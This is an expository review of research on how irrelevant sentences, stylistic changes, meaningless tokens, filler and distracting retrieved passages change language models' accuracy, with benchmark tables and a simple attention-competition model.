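Exam writers normally choose each fact in a question for a reason, and GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" is consistent with treating the extra sentence as a deliberate clue. But a solver who thought carefully about the writer's intentions would also notice that a joke about a novel is a very strange way to give a clue about a virus.

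GPT-4o always drew the term in the added sentence from a wrong option, so the sentence is evidence against that option, but the models treated it as evidence in favor. Anyone who knew how the sentences were written could rule that option out and improve their chance of guessing correctly among four options from 25% to 33%. The models couldn't have known this from a single question, so it doesn't excuse their mistakes. However, a model trained on such questions could learn to avoid whichever option the added sentence mentions instead of learning to ignore the sentence.

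### Sentences that point to the right answer

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built a harsher benchmark called MedQA-TD. They had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, again either figures of speech or facts about other people. For each question, they kept the candidate that most increased the same model's preference for a wrong answer over the right one. The results therefore show how much damage a sentence chosen this way can do, but are little guide to the effect of a typical one.

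| Accuracy | No added sentence | MedDistractQA | MedQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

All nine open models that Hong and colleagues tested lost between 19 and 32 points on each type of sentence, although a different model had selected the sentences. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently reviewed 100 of the questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the right answer. Their review is better evidence that the sentences were irrelevant than an audit by language models, though it covers only a sample.

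When the extra sentence was added, models chose the wrong answer it was written to suggest 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without it. In one case, adding "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" changed Llama's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells.

Hong and colleagues then tried sentences that pointed to the right option. Four models averaged about 65% on the original questions. Their average fell to 40.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option and rose to 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. A sentence about a parrot's feathers is equally out of place in a medical case whichever option it points to, so its strangeness can't explain why accuracy fell in one condition and rose in the other. The models were using the sentence as a clue, and when the researchers blocked all attention to it, accuracy returned to 64.4% and 65.0% in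 the two conditions, close to the original level.

Adding more odd sentences didn't increase the harm either. The researchers inserted up to three more into each question, taken from other questions and sharing no content words with the answer options, and these weakened the original distractor's influence. Under a simple distribution-shift explanation, errors should increase as the case becomes less like a normal one.

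For these models, using the sentence as a clue is probably not a reasonable reading. A reader who used it only because they assumed the writer was being helpful would stop once told that some of the information was irrelevant. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information always lowered accuracy on MedQA-TD, by half a point or less. Llama's written reasoning about the parrot described the detail as a red herring and then used it as a clue anyway. The results look more like a direct association between the words in the sentence and the words in an option, which the model's stated judgement doesn't override.

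Having a model first rewrite the question without the irrelevant parts worked better for Llama, whose accuracy rose from 40.7% to 55.7%. Qwen3-8B gained only 2.8 points. When the rewritten question still contained the distractor, models gained at most 0.9 points, so almost all of the benefit came from removing it.

### Extra spaces and worried patients

Real patients' messages vary in style as well as in content. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote messages from cancer patients and from a medical forum on Reddit in nine ways. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the patient sound unsure or more expressive, and others added typos, exclamation marks or extra spaces, or changed the capitalisation. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered whether each patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come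 in for a visit, and whether they should receive a test or referral.

Recommendations about managing at home changed most. The rate of change was 12.9% for expressive language, 9.8% for unsure language, 7.0% for typos and 6.4% for extra spaces. Most rewrites also tended to shift recommendations towards less care.

These rewrites mostly alter the form of a message without adding a fact, so they test something slightly different from an extra sentence. They also vary in how irrelevant they are. Extra spaces tell a doctor almost nothing about an illness, but a patient who writes that she "possibly" has chest pain has given weaker evidence of it than one who says she has it. Gender can also help with a diagnosis. The researchers removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but many other illnesses are more common in one sex. And because a small language model did the rewriting for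 gender and tone, it may have accidentally changed some of the medical content. The results for typos and spaces are the best evidence that irrelevant changes matter, because those changes were made by simple text-editing rules and suggest no particular diagnosis.

Gourabathina says in MIT News that developers often train and test such models on exam questions, while people use them for different tasks. That would be a kind of distribution shift, but the study didn't compare models with different training data, so it can't show whether the shift was the cause.

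A companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), tested how people respond. In it, 36 medical students answered the same three questions. Three students read each of the 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of one case. The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive than people to changes in gender and style. They compared answers using mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original version is a good guide to the answer to the rewritten one.

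This measure is unfair to the models. Mutual information is necessarily low when answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals. A model that answers "no" to every version of every case scores zero, although its answer never changes. The students' answers varied much more, so the students could score higher even if they changed their answers between versions of the same case more often.

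The students did change their recommendations when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, or into a summary of that conversation. They recommended fewer tests and more care at home, while the models' recommendations stayed much the same. Some of the students' shift may be reasonable, because a conversation or summary can leave out medical facts from the original case.

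## Exam questions preceded by meaningless words

A clause about small kiwis or a patient's worried tone might seem relevant to some readers, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake. Invented words give no reason to change an answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues put strings such as "qzdk" and "dhnypju" in front of exam questions and measured how accuracy changed on each question. These strings are also very unlike ordinary text, so if unfamiliar input is enough to lower accuracy, they should lower it.

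The researchers generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that were too common in English. They drew from this list to make ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, or roughly 3,000 invented words. The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with a context sent as a separate message before the question, using each context twice. Six models answered without a reasoning phase, and the two that can't turn reasoning off used the lowest setting.

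### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose that, on a ten-question test, added text lowers a model's chance of getting one question right from 90% to 40%, raises its chance on another from 20% to 70%, and makes no difference to the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same, although the model now behaves very differently on two questions.

To detect such cases, let Δᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly with added text, averaged over the ten contexts, minus its chance without it. For N questions,

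average change = (1/N) × sum of Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) × sum of |Δᵢ|.

A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ. In the example, the average change is 0, instability is 10 points, and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Random variation inflates the last two measures. If a model has a 50% chance on a question and the added text does nothing, its scores in two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by about 13 points on average. Among many such questions, the worst tenth would appear to lose about 28 points. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing simulated "with text" and "without text" results from the same set of answers given without the text, then subtracted the average noise from their measurements. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA, this correction reduced worst-tail degradation from 28.9 points to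 12.2.

The correction is probably too strong. True instability can't be smaller than the average change, but the corrected instability of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA is 1.2 points, and its average accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The researchers also used half of the answers to pick the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss. This gave a larger loss in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA.

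### The worst tenth of questions

The table gives corrected results for five of the models on GPQA.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
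| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy barely changed on any of the four benchmarks, and its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell most on GPQA. Mistral Large 3 lost about half its accuracy points on the worst tenth in three of the four benchmarks. (On GPQA that tenth is only 19 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.) DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell 5.9 points on SimpleQA, while Gemini's rose 8.5 points on GPQA when thousands of meaningless words preceded the questions.

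Most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most damaged tenth together accounted for 88% of all the change.

One of the published examples asks for 22 / 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 started with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the invented words. Without them, its explanation reached 20 and it corrected itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The words helped in another example, which asks which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without them and correctly chose E with them.

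### Why the average barely moves

Meaningless text corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains a similar pattern in compressed models, such as copies that store their weights less precisely. Compression usually changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

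Their explanation is that a model's right answers usually have a large lead over the next option and its wrong answers a small one, so the wrong answers change more easily. In one model with 70 billion weights, compression changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. If such a model originally got 60 of 100 four-option questions right, about three right answers would become wrong. About five wrong answers would also change, roughly two of them to the right option. Five answers would therefore switch between right and wrong, but the score would only fall from 60 to 59.

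Stable averages with many changed answers don't require unfamiliar input, since compression produces them without changing the input. Ordinary changes to a prompt also produce this pattern, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports it when researchers paraphrase questions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 models judged portraits in six passes with different sets of labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 26% of the portraits, although some of those changes were random variation between runs.

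If small leads are the reason, a model should change most on questions it was already unsure about. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer without added text, so uncertainty is highest when p is 50%. It correlated at 0.21 with the squared size of the change, and almost not at all with the change's direction. The 0.21 correlation is modest, but noise in the data would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43.

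They also had three language models flag questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information. These flags predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change, so the flips don't seem to come from questions with two reasonable readings.

These results are consistent with the invented words shifting a model's scores slightly in an arbitrary direction, changing its answer when the decision was close. Distribution shift could produce this pattern, but so could many other disturbances.

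### Each model has its own weak questions

The affected questions barely overlap between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 most damaged questions shared about eight on average, compared with about five expected by chance. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between models, because when the researchers randomly split a single model's answers into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

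A GPQA question after 3,000 invented words is presumably about equally strange to any model trained on web text. Strangeness therefore can't determine which questions change, though it could still expose each model's own arbitrary responses. Those responses don't come mainly from random starting weights that training never changed, because the versions of Gemma 4 12B before and after chat training share the same starting weights, yet their changes had a correlation of only 0.01.

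### Three invented words are enough

Ten tokens of this text, or about three invented words, already had a measurable effect on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing at about 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's continued to grow up to 10,000. (None of this involves finding a fact in a long document, where length causes other problems.)

Adding 10 tokens mostly affects different questions than adding 10,000 does, so more text doesn't simply push the same answers further in the same direction. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between those caused by 10 and 10,000 it was 0.08.

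Rarity can't explain the growth either. Three random strings before an exam question already have practically no chance of occurring in training, and 3,000 can't be much rarer. The distribution-shift explanation could account for the growth if shift is measured by an input's distance from the training data instead of its rarity, but GPT-5.5's early leveling off would still need explaining.

### Conversation does more than gibberish

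Zhang and colleagues then replaced the invented words with more natural kinds of irrelevant text and tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The replacements were random tokens from a model's vocabulary, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark.

On both benchmarks, the conversation caused the most instability, even though it is the most ordinary of these inputs. Chat models train on conversations of questions and answers. Resemblance to the task explains this result better than unfamiliarity does, as it did for the fairground problem with an extra fact about riding. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, gibberish should have caused the most instability. Earlier answers can also show the model how to reply, for instance how briefly, so their influence may be partly reasonable.

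The invented words caused the most worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the least on SimpleQA. Copying words from the context can't explain this degradation, because the invented words have almost nothing in common with the questions or answers.

Different kinds of added text tended to affect some of the same questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, the correlation was 0.70. So for a given model, many kinds of added text seem able to change the answers to particular questions.

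Written reasoning removed much of the effect. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable at low reasoning effort, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst tail further. The invented words were still in the prompt, so the input was no more familiar than before. Reasoning probably helps by giving a model a chance to detect slips such as 11 + 9 = 19. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors nearly disappeared, but it still misread questions and misapplied rules. Half-remembered facts are harder to check by reasoning, which may be why SimpleQA improved less.

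### Instability grows during training

The developers of Olmo 3 published copies of the model saved at many points in its training, so Zhang and colleagues could see when the instability appeared. They tested these copies on MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test, with 1,000 tokens of added text. Instability increased gradually during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Training on example answers then increased it a lot but barely improved accuracy. Training on people's or models' preferences between answers increased it further.

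Two other models also had greater worst-tail degradation after their later training. It rose from 13.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 21.3 in the finished version, and from 24.5 to 40.7 in Gemma 4 12B.

The increase during pretraining does not fit the distribution-shift explanation well, because training on more text should leave fewer inputs unfamiliar. However, a model that can only guess has little accuracy to lose, so some increase is almost inevitable as it learns. An early checkpoint of Olmo scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing among four options. Its accuracy still fell by 17.7 points on the worst tenth of questions, probably because the invented words changed which letter it tended to pick.

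The later increase fits distribution shift better. Chat training uses mostly clean questions and answers, which could narrow the range of inputs that a model handles reliably. But part of the increase may come from the measure. If later training pushes a model's probabilities closer to 0% and 100%, the same change of answer counts as a larger change in probability.

The choice of training data also seems to matter. Further training that early copy on general questions and answers raised worst-tail degradation to 20.0 points, while training it on mathematics, code and reasoning lowered it to 16.1. Both improved accuracy by about the same amount. Only one model was trained on each data mixture, so the comparison is a weak basis for choosing training data.

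### When meaningless text helps

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that inserting a row of slashes between a model's general instructions and a mathematics question improved average accuracy. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the problem about Maria's soap.) All six models they tested did better on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-32B rose from 17.6% to 22.8% on AIME 2024, a gain of one or two problems out of 30.

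Their explanation starts with the competition for attention between the slashes and the original tokens. In the first layer,

new attention output = λ × (original attention output) + b,

where λ is less than 1 and b comes from the slashes, much as in the formula for yes-or-no questions about images. Because the slashes are identical, b is a small shift in nearly the same direction for every token.

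The result then passes through neurons, many of which output values (activations) close to zero. Shi and colleagues argue that the shift leaves fewer activations close to zero and more that are large. Digits, mathematical operators and words such as "and" have an especially high share of near-zero activations, so strengthening these activations could help with mathematics.

To test this, the researchers left out the slashes and pushed near-zero activations away from zero directly. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0% with neither change, 44.9% with slashes and 45.8% with the direct method. Changing the activations can evidently improve scores, but the slashes might still work in some other way. The direct method adds random amounts and helps only with certain settings. The mathematical argument is a little inconsistent, because it first describes b as a shift in one direction and then treats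 it as random noise that averages zero.

The gains also depend on what text is inserted, how much of it, and where. In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.0% with slashes between the instructions and the question, and 72.4% without them. Slashes before the instructions gave 69.6%, and slashes at a random position gave 51.2%. Slashes at the end of the prompt gave 0%, because the model just repeated them. Question marks lowered the score to 69.6%, even in the best position and with the best-performing number of them. Too many slashes also lowered the score, as did a random sentence.

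A row of slashes is common in computer code, so it may be somewhat familiar to a model. But 55 repetitions of "he" also helped, and those must be rare before a mathematics problem. Unfamiliar text is therefore not always harmful. The gains on individual questions in the study of invented words also suggest this.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for unrelated text that improves a model's answers. They had a language model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona, for example, without any words connected to the task. They kept the instructions that worked best on practice questions and tested them on new ones. With these instructions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises instructions about the task itself. For three smaller models, the unrelated instructions did about as well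 as the best alternative. An instruction about tone or format can change how fully a model writes out its answer, so these gains may come from that rather than from shifted activations.

Filler between the question and the answer may also improve accuracy by giving a model more positions at which to work on the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum, a scrambled Latin placeholder text, worked just as well. But filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

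Extra computation can't explain why slashes placed before the question help, because attention reaches only earlier tokens and the question comes after the slashes. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that, in different tasks, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found signs that familiarity matters as well. They put between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens just before the word "Answer:" at the end of a prompt. The right kind and amount of filler raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points, with the largest gains in the smallest model. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the level of guessing.

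Jang and colleagues attribute the collapse to such long repetition being rare in training text, but they didn't measure how rare it is. They also report that one of the models could process only 1,024 tokens, so a length limit may have caused part of the collapse. Better evidence comes from shorter lengths, where more than 64 padding tokens (placeholders that models normally learn to ignore) severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has no padding token, so Jang and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead, and Llama's accuracy rose.

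## Long documents with a few misleading passages

Adding text to a prompt makes it longer and may also distract the model from the relevant part. Many systems now answer questions from large collections of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program called a retriever finds passages that may be relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Some contain the answer, while others are on the same topic but don't. Agents collect similar clutter from the tools they use. If length causes the harm, removing any text should help, but if misleading passages cause it, the choice of what to remove matters more.

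### The same question in a longer prompt

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, if Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, is Samantha Arnold younger than Julian Barton? They expanded each fact into a paragraph and added padding to make prompts of up to 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%.

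Some of the padding repeated the same two paragraphs, adding length but no new content. Accuracy still fell, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. In most models, book extracts did more harm than paragraphs from other questions of the same kind, whereas distractors that resemble the task are usually worse. One reason may be that the paragraphs from other questions never mentioned the people in the question, so a model could use names to identify the relevant paragraphs, as in the chains of facts that Gupta and colleagues tested. A statement about Julie Baker's age is also unusual in the middle of a novel, so unfamiliarity may have added to the harm.

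A model could fail on a long prompt because it can't find the relevant part. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, checked for this by having models recite that part word for word in a separate test. Each prompt had the facts at the start, the question at the end and essays in between. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

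The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, which have almost no content, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question.

| Accuracy, without filler → with 30,000 masked tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
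| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

The content of masked tokens can't influence the answer or reduce the attention given to other tokens. Masked tokens only increase the distance between the facts and the question, which affects the result because these models encode how far apart tokens are. Du and colleagues connect the drop in performance with earlier research that traced similar failures to a bias in the positions that occur in training. This is a distribution-shift explanation in which the distance is unfamiliar rather than the words.

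Distance can't be the only cause, though, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the researchers put the spaces first and the facts right next to the question. In that test the models could still attend to the spaces, and thousands of spaces in a row are a strange input. Nobody combined the two controls by masking filler that comes before everything else, but these two models encode only relative distances, so the calculation would then be almost the same as for the short prompt. The harm from "length alone" therefore probably comes both from distance and from what the filler does when the model attends to it.

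Commercial models of the time were mostly less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU and seven on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on GSM8K. A Claude model's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing, so the model was probably refusing to answer or using the wrong format. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells search software, found that 18 models became less reliable as input grew, even on simple tasks.

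Newer reasoning models still lose some accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", before olympiad mathematics problems. Five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points, and their written reasoning became 14% to 51% shorter. Most of the missing reasoning was checking that the models would otherwise have done after reaching a first answer. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs barely changed the results for the two models tested, so the subject of the added text hardly mattered. On-topic distractors, by contrast, tend to lengthen reasoning, although *Lost in the Noise* reports that longer distractors do not lengthen it further. Length and content therefore seem to do harm in different ways.

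Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare to a small reasoning model's input shortened its reasoning by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. To test whether unfamiliar input was the cause, Rodionov and colleagues trained the model on examples that included up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Afterwards, the Shakespeare shortened its reasoning by only 2% but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points. Unfamiliarity therefore explains most of the shortening but only a small part of the lost accuracy.

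### Misleading passages at a fixed length

Content also does harm when length stays the same. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, kept both the length of the prompt and the position of the relevant information constant, and found that questions became harder as the number of documents increased. (This is a different Levy.)

A single misleading passage can change a model's answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them not to answer if the passage didn't contain the answer. They classed a passage as hard if the model's probability of answering anyway was above 80%, and as weak if it was below 20%. They then put each kind of passage next to one that did contain the answer. Hard passages lowered the accuracy of seven models by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and weak ones by 0.5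 to 5.4.

One test question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage gives the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the experiment, describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

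Better search can make the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting to a language model. Amiraz and colleagues found this effect among the top-ranked passages when they added a second program to re-rank the search results. If both programs rank an irrelevant passage highly, it is probably also more likely to mislead the model.

These tests used one distractor at a time. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied what happens as hard distractors make up more of a prompt whose length doesn't change. They placed one gold passage at random among distractors, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and used three kinds of distractor:

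- Easy distractors repeated the same few sentences about green grass, a blue sky and a yellow sun.
- Random distractors were arbitrary passages from Wikipedia.
- Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the question, after GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer.

Each passage was about 100 to 150 tokens long, so the longest prompts contained roughly a thousand.

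For Qwen2.5-7B, with easy filler and questions that people had typed into Google, making 10% of the distractors hard (about a hundred passages) caused 58% of the performance loss from making them all hard. If every hard passage did the same harm, it would have caused 10%. Steep early losses were common across models and datasets, though in some settings the first 10% caused no more than 10% of the loss. Each setting had only 200 questions, so some of this variation is noise.

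This harm doesn't require unfamiliar input. The hard distractors are ordinary encyclopedia text that a search might return. A prompt that repeats the colour of the grass for 128,000 tokens is much stranger, yet accuracy fell as ordinary passages replaced the repetition. Prompts this long may be rare in training, but length can't explain the difference because it was the same throughout.

### Why the first hard passages matter most

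Gao and colleagues attribute the early drop to competition for attention. Suppose an attention head at the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer, gives every token in the gold passage a score of z. Tokens in easy distractors score z − Δₑ, and tokens in hard distractors score z − Δₕ, where Δₕ is smaller than Δₑ. The remaining tokens, such as those in the instructions, score z − Δₒ.

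Let G be the number of tokens in the gold passage, D the number in distractors and O the number elsewhere. If a fraction p of the distractor tokens are hard, softmax gives the gold passage a share of

G exp(z) / [G exp(z) + (1 − p)D exp(z − Δₑ) + pD exp(z − Δₕ) + O exp(z − Δₒ)].

Dividing the top and bottom by G exp(z) gives

share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a = (D/G) exp(−Δₑ), b = (D/G) exp(−Δₕ) and c = (O/G) exp(−Δₒ). The number a measures how strongly the distractors would compete if they were all easy, and b how strongly they would compete if they were all hard. (The published version leaves out G, which changes the sizes of a, b and c but not the shape of the curve.)

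Because Δₕ is smaller than Δₑ, b is larger than a. Each increase in p therefore adds to the denominator, and the share falls. Its slope is

−(b − a) / (1 + a + c + p(b − a))²,

which is steepest at p = 0 and becomes gentler as the denominator grows. The same number of extra hard passages makes less difference once there are already many of them.

In a long context, a and b can be much larger than 1 and c. The gold passage's share, compared with its share when there are no hard distractors, is then approximately

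1 / (1 + p(r − 1)), where r = b/a = exp(Δₑ − Δₕ).

If the gap between the two margins is 3.5, then r is about 33, so one hard token receives as much attention as 33 easy ones.

| Hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention left on the gold passage | 100% | 76% | 24% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

Making 10% of the distractors hard cuts attention to the gold passage by 76%, and making all of them hard cuts it by 97%, only 21 points more.

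To check the assumption about the margins, the researchers measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 1% to 2% of attention heads that attend most strongly to the gold passage. The margin was about 7 to 10 for easy distractors and 2 to 3 for hard ones. The gap between the two averaged 5.8, which means a hard token draws about as much attention as 340 easy ones. The gap narrowed from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so hard passages had the largest advantage over easy ones when there were few of them.

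These measurements support the assumption, but they don't show that lost attention causes the wrong answers. Gao and colleagues sharpened softmax, which should give more attention to the highest-scoring tokens and so to the gold passage, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. The team suggests that the change disrupted a model trained with ordinary softmax. That may well be right, but no direct test has yet confirmed the theory.

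A curve of this shape could also arise without any competition for attention. If each hard passage independently had a 1% chance of misleading the model, the chance that at least one of 100 passages would do so is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and for 1,000 passages it is almost 100%. The first tenth of the passages would then cause about 63% of the loss, close to the 58% measured for Qwen.

### Filtering and shortening

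Under either explanation, removing most of the hard distractors may help little if some remain. In the example above, reducing their share from 100% to 10% restores the gold passage's attention to only 24% of its original level.

Gao and colleagues tested filtering by shortening prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in two ways. One set started with 80% hard and 20% random distractors, and the researchers removed only hard ones. The other started with the reverse mix, and they removed only random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both sets until the prompts were 47,000 tokens long. The first set did better only in the last step, when its share of hard distractors fell from 44% to 3% and the second set's rose from 56% to 97%.

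In another experiment, the researchers shortened prompts while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the prompts became shorter, but the share of hard distractors made little difference. Filtering therefore helped mainly by shortening the prompt, except when it removed almost all the hard distractors.

Competition for attention doesn't fully explain this. When hard distractors dominate, the gold passage's share of attention depends mostly on the total number of hard-distractor tokens. Reducing hard distractors from 80% to 20% of a fixed-length prompt cuts that number to a quarter. Shortening the prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens with a fixed mixture cuts it to about a fifth. If competition were the full explanation, the two changes should help about equally, but only shortening made a clear difference. The narrowing gap between the margins may account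 for some of the discrepancy. Otherwise, length must itself do some harm, as the experiment with masked tokens also suggests.

This is a reason for people who build retrieval systems to include fewer passages and keep misleading ones out. Training models on irrelevant passages can also help. Du and colleagues instead had the model copy out the relevant facts, then answer from them in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the model finding the right facts, which is presumably easier among essays than among passages on the same topic.

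### Random passages that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that adding random Wikipedia passages sometimes improved accuracy, which appears to contradict all this. MPT, an open model, answered 21.5% of questions correctly with only the gold passage and 29.3% with four random passages in front of it. Llama 2 improved from 56.4% to 58.6% with 14 random passages, although a single one lowered its accuracy to 48.6%. Accuracy also depended heavily on position, and Llama 2 scored only 35.3% when the 14 random passages came between the gold passage and the question.

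Cuconasu and colleagues also tried real search results, which may or may not contain the answer. Putting 15 random passages before four search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and sentences made of random words helped too. They suggest that models can produce bad output when their attention is too concentrated on a few tokens, and that random text may spread it out.

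In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results but attributed much of the gain to the required answer format and a limit on response length. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or the code "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens. Many responses counted as wrong because they were incomplete or used the code unnecessarily. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of Llama 3's responses were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores where the answer should have been. Adding random passages made such failures less common.

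The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed responses of up to 100 tokens.

| Accuracy, gold passage alone → with 14 random passages | Original set-up | Revised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
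| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

In the revised set-up, 14 random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. A single hard passage lowered it much more in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues, although some of the models were different.

With another wording of the instructions, random passages still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%. Random text can therefore still help in some settings, as rows of slashes sometimes do in mathematics. Mazuryk and colleagues tried their revised prompts only with the gold passage next to the question. The original prompt's restrictions may also explain the larger gains with real search results, but this has not been tested.

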